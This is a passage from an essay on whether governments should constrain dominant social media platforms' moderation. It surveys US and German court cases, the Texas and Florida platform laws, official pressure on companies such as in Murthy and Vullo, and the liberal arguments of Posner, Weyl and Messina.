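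Marsh could have spoken from a public highway thirty feet from the shops without trespassing, as Justice Stanley Reed pointed out in dissent. The majority protected her anyway, because the company was running a town and the people who lived there needed information as much as other citizens did. So the case critics of platforms cite most often doesn't rest on the argument from alternatives, at least as it applies to speakers. It fits better with the First Amendment's treatment of ordinary towns, which may not ban a pamphlet even if readers can buy it five miles away.

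The Court extended this reasoning to a shopping centre in 1968 but had abandoned the extension by 1976. *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019) narrowed the reasoning further. New York requires cable companies to set aside channels for the public, and New York City had chosen a private non-profit to run Manhattan's. The non-profit suspended two producers after they made a film criticising it. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the First Amendment did not bind the non-profit. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that a private body counts as the state only in a few circumstances, such as when it performs a job that governments have traditionally and exclusively done. He counted running elections or a company town as such a job, but not hosting other people's speech.

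Kavanaugh's test depends on history, not on how much power a company has. Even if everyone had to use one platform to speak, its owner would still count as a private actor, because governments never had a monopoly on hosting speech. Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent looked at where the channel operator's authority came from. The city had a duty to provide an open channel, and she thought it could not shed that duty by hiring someone else to run it.

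German courts have taken a middle position. In July 2021 the Federal Court of Justice weighed Facebook's freedom to run its business against the free speech of two users whose posts Facebook had removed as hate speech. The court let Facebook ban some legal speech, but required it to tell users when it removes a post, to warn them before it suspends an account, and to give reasons and a chance to reply. Facebook's terms provided for none of this, so it had to restore the posts. The ruling gives users procedural rights but leaves the company free to choose its rules, which most classical liberals would find easier to accept than a German version of *Marsh*.

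### Treating a platform as a railway

In April 2021 the Supreme Court threw out, as moot, a ruling that President Trump had violated the First Amendment by blocking critics on Twitter. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed, but wrote separately that the case was odd because Trump had only kept a few people from replying to his posts, while Twitter had since banned him from the whole platform. Thomas suggested that legislatures might treat the dominant platforms as common carriers, like railways and telephone companies, which have to serve everyone.

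He also answered the objection that people can speak elsewhere, arguing that alternatives matter only if they are comparable. Someone can always avoid a toll bridge or a train, he wrote, and "swim the Charles River or hike the Oregon Trail". Hume made a similar point about a man who could leave a ship only by jumping into the sea.

Within five months, Florida and Texas had passed laws along these lines. Texas barred platforms with more than 50 million monthly users in the United States from removing people or posts because of their viewpoint. Florida barred platforms from expelling political candidates and imposed many other rules. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that in court, Texas stressed the platforms' market power and pointed out that its law let users filter what they didn't want to see.

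A trial judge blocked the Texas law in December 2021 and, Pollard reports, rejected the claim that platforms are common carriers. The Fifth Circuit disagreed and, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *NetChoice LLC v. Paxton*, likened platforms to "indispensable conduits for transporting information". Texas could enforce its law for less than three weeks in May 2022 before the Supreme Court blocked it again.

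In an article for the Hoover Institution, David Henderson mainly objects that people who want laws limiting what platforms can remove think only of the posts they would like to protect. He imagines the Ku Klux Klan asking YouTube to show its rallies. The Klan videos he found there all came from its critics. A rule against viewpoint discrimination would make YouTube accept the Klan's own videos unless it also removed the critics' videos. Henderson adds that a platform required to accept everything would fill up with pornography. That is less of a problem under the Texas law, which would let a platform ban a whole subject.

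People don't generally blame telephone companies for carrying the Klan's calls. A caller reaches only someone who picks up, whereas a platform chooses which posts to show people who didn't ask for them. A duty to carry everything therefore suits messaging, e-mail and payments better than a feed. The trade associations fighting the Florida law seem to agree, since they left those services out of their narrower claim.

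In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled on both laws together. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform expresses itself when it uses its own standards to decide which posts appear in its main feed and in what order. She wrote that a government needs a special justification to interfere, and that preferring a different mix of opinions doesn't qualify. She saw few greater dangers to free expression than letting a government alter private speech "to achieve its own conception of speech nirvana". But the Court sent both cases back because neither lower court had considered everything the laws covered.

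American judges give some weight to a lack of alternatives. In the 1990s the Supreme Court let Congress make cable companies carry local television stations, partly because a cable company could silence a station "with a mere flick of the switch". But in 1974 it had refused to let Florida make newspapers print replies from candidates they had attacked, although Florida argued that few cities still had more than one paper. A platform is more like the newspaper for a reader, who can open another app on the same phone, and more like the cable company for a musician whose listeners are all on it.

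Both sides claimed *Moody* as a victory. NetChoice, one of the trade associations, says the Court upheld its central First Amendment arguments. Iorio (2024), a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, called the decision "a huge blow" to the industry's habit of asking courts to strike down whole laws before anyone has tried to comply with them. They are describing different parts of the ruling, and later events support both readings.

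A federal judge found in *Order Denying Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida, 2026) that the First Amendment protects feeds that mix human rules with algorithms, and that much of Florida's social media law is unconstitutional in many of its uses. One provision is impossible to obey because it forbids platforms to place a candidate's posts above or below anything else. Another requires platforms to apply their standards consistently, while other provisions demand special treatment for candidates and news organisations. The judge thought the consistency rule "invites arbitrary enforcement". But he wouldn't strike the law down without a trial. Atkins (2026) reported in *Free Speech Fight Over Fla. Social Media Law Goes To Trial* that it was set for September.

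In the meantime, the parties have followed an earlier ruling that blocked most of the law but left a few duties in place. Platforms covered by the Florida law must publish their standards, announce changes to them and let users see how many people viewed their posts. These duties do little for a candidate banned from a platform, but they address the problem of rankings and rules that outsiders can't see.

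Florida has had more success with a law about children. The Free Speech Center's *Fla. wins key ruling allowing it to enforce law* (2026) reports that in October an appeals court let the state ban accounts for children under 14, because the court found that the ban probably doesn't depend on what people say.

### What officials do with the power they have

Classical liberals object to every one of these remedies because the state would have to write the rules, decide who has broken them and punish violators, and the state is the institution people find hardest to leave. If YouTube moderates badly, a viewer can at least try a rival, but a law that makes YouTube moderate badly also binds its large rivals, so she loses those alternatives.

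A power to constrain firms can also outlast the people who wanted it. Republican legislators in Texas wrote a rule against viewpoint discrimination with conservative users in mind, but if a Democrat later became attorney general, that person would decide which removals to challenge in court. Officials can also use such a power for purposes that no statute mentions, because a company that needs a regulator's approval has good reason to do the regulator favours. Milton Friedman hoped that firms would check the state, but they can do so only if they can oppose it without seriously endangering their business.

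*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) shows how an official could use ordinary regulatory power to punish speech, even without any authority over political opinions. Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates insurers. According to the NRA's complaint, after a 2018 school shooting in Florida she told executives of Lloyd's, the London insurance market, that she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups, and Lloyd's agreed. The Supreme Court, which had to assume that these allegations were true, held unanimously that an official may not coerce private parties in order to punish speech she dislikes. Even so, an appeals court found in 2025 that Vullo was immune from the NRA's claim for damages.

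In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five users alleged that the Biden administration had pushed social media platforms to remove posts about covid and elections. The Court ruled by six votes to three that they could not sue, because they hadn't shown that pressure from officials, rather than the platforms' own judgment, had caused any particular removal. Justice Amy Coney Barrett noted that the platforms had begun removing such posts before most of the pressure started. Justice Samuel Alito dissented, arguing that at least one user had proved that the White House coerced Facebook.

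Facebook's documents suggest that government pressure had some effect. In 2021 one of its executives asked colleagues why the company had been removing the claim that covid was man-made. The answer, which a congressional committee later published, was that Facebook had been "under pressure from the administration and others to do more". So a government helped shape a rule that covered more people than any government's own rule could. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that the pressure had been wrong, but that the decisions were ultimately Facebook's.

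A more recent case involved the government's power to review mergers. In September 2025 the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, Brendan Carr, hinted that broadcasters might suffer for airing remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel. Nexstar, which needed the commission's approval to buy another chain of stations for $6.2 billion, dropped the show, and ABC suspended Kimmel. Nexstar said it had acted on its own. Many viewers cancelled their subscriptions to services owned by Disney, ABC's parent, which may have done more to protect Kimmel than any law. He was back on ABC within a week.

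These cases support the classical liberals' claim that officials use powers over companies to influence speech and that courts are slow to stop them. But the officials in *Murthy* had none of the remedies now proposed for platforms. They could draw press attention and hint that Congress might weaken Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Officials could still do both if the government adopted no new remedies.

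Breaking up a dominant platform could also strengthen the check on the state, because an official who wanted a story buried would have to persuade more companies. If each company has a 30 per cent chance of defying him, the chance that at least one does is 66 per cent with three companies (1 − 0.7³) and 99.9 per cent with twenty. The calculation assumes that companies decide independently, which they may not do if he threatens to change a law that protects all of them.

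Small companies may also be less able to resist government pressure. In 2013 American investigators demanded the encryption keys of Lavabit, an e-mail service with about 400,000 users, including Edward Snowden. A judge fined its owner $5,000 a day until he handed them over, and he then closed the business. When the FBI wanted Apple to write software to unlock a dead gunman's iPhone in 2016, Apple refused and could afford to fight the order in court, and the FBI found another way in. In a market of small firms, more people might be willing to refuse officials, but fewer might be able to stay in business after doing so.

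Remedies differ in how much leverage they give officials over companies. A choice screen rule, which requires phones to show a list of browsers in random order, gives officials little to bargain with. Florida's consistency rule would let them choose which of a platform's millions of removals to fine it for. Merger review and open-ended conduct orders are closer to Florida's rule than to the choice screen. Someone who accepts the classical liberal objection therefore has a reason to prefer interoperability and choice screens, even though their measured effects have been small so far.

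### Two liberal answers

In their 2018 essay *Liberty versus Monopoly*, the law professor Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl argue that libertarians have misjudged where the danger to liberty lies, because a monopoly taxes people just as a government does. Suppose that competition would keep the price of a shirt at $10. If the state adds a 20 per cent sales tax, the customer pays $12. If a monopolist charges $12, the customer pays the same amount, but the extra $2 goes to shareholders and she has no vote on how they spend it. An employer who can hold wages down taxes his workers in the same way.

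Posner and Weyl think Friedman was wrong to treat the competitive markets of the 1950s as natural. Friedman tended to think that private unregulated monopoly was the least bad option, because changing conditions would probably undermine it. Posner and Weyl answer that vigorous antitrust enforcement since the New Deal had kept markets competitive. They compare Friedman's circle to people who look at a city with little crime and conclude that it doesn't need police.

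Their evidence for the size of the problem is weaker. They cite a study in which this "monopoly tax" rose from about 20 per cent in the 1950s and 1960s to nearly 70 per cent, more than twice what governments take. That figure is the average markup over the cost of making one more unit. If a software company spends $2 per customer on writing a program and $1 on running it, and charges $3, its markup is 200 per cent but its profit is zero. The published version of the study found that the average markup rose from 21 to 61 per cent, while the average profit rate rose only from 1 to 8 per cent. Most of the supposed tax seems to pay for things like research and offices.

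The comparison with tax also sheds little light on censorship, since most platforms charge their users nothing. Posner and Weyl's remedies are more useful here. They would stop dominant companies from buying young rivals, as Facebook bought Instagram. But they don't want antitrust officials to become general regulators, and they think that nationalising or regulating the platforms would usually replace one overbearing power with a worse one. They would rather build up private organisations to bargain with the companies, as unions and artists' royalty agencies have done elsewhere. Their example is a union for the people whose data train AI systems. The union could also check the quality of what users see, so that the platforms wouldn't have to. A musicians' union could do more for a member expelled from a platform than she could do alone, provided that losing all the union's members would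 hurt the platform.

In *Private Censorship*, the philosopher J. P. Messina accepts that employers, publishers, platforms and search engines can censor people, and that they are often wrong to do so. Calling an act censorship doesn't settle whether the state should stop it, because the company may be using its own freedom to speak, associate and control its property. Messina generally favors criticism, competition and better habits among those with the power to censor over laws that would force them to carry speech they reject.

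On Messina's view, a platform that expels a musician for her politics may be wronging her, and other people should say so, but it is acting within its rights. That is easier to accept if she can take her audience to another platform. Public criticism works on a company mainly because customers might leave, as Disney's did, and a company that expects to keep its customers can ignore the criticism. So Messina's answer is most persuasive where Posner and Weyl's policies have already succeeded.

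Posner and Weyl's answer also has a weak point. They want the Federal Trade Commission to use its merger powers more often, but say that antitrust must keep to clear economic standards so that it doesn't become "a lever for political manipulation of industry". The Commission used those same powers to write its rule about Omnicom and advertisers' politics.
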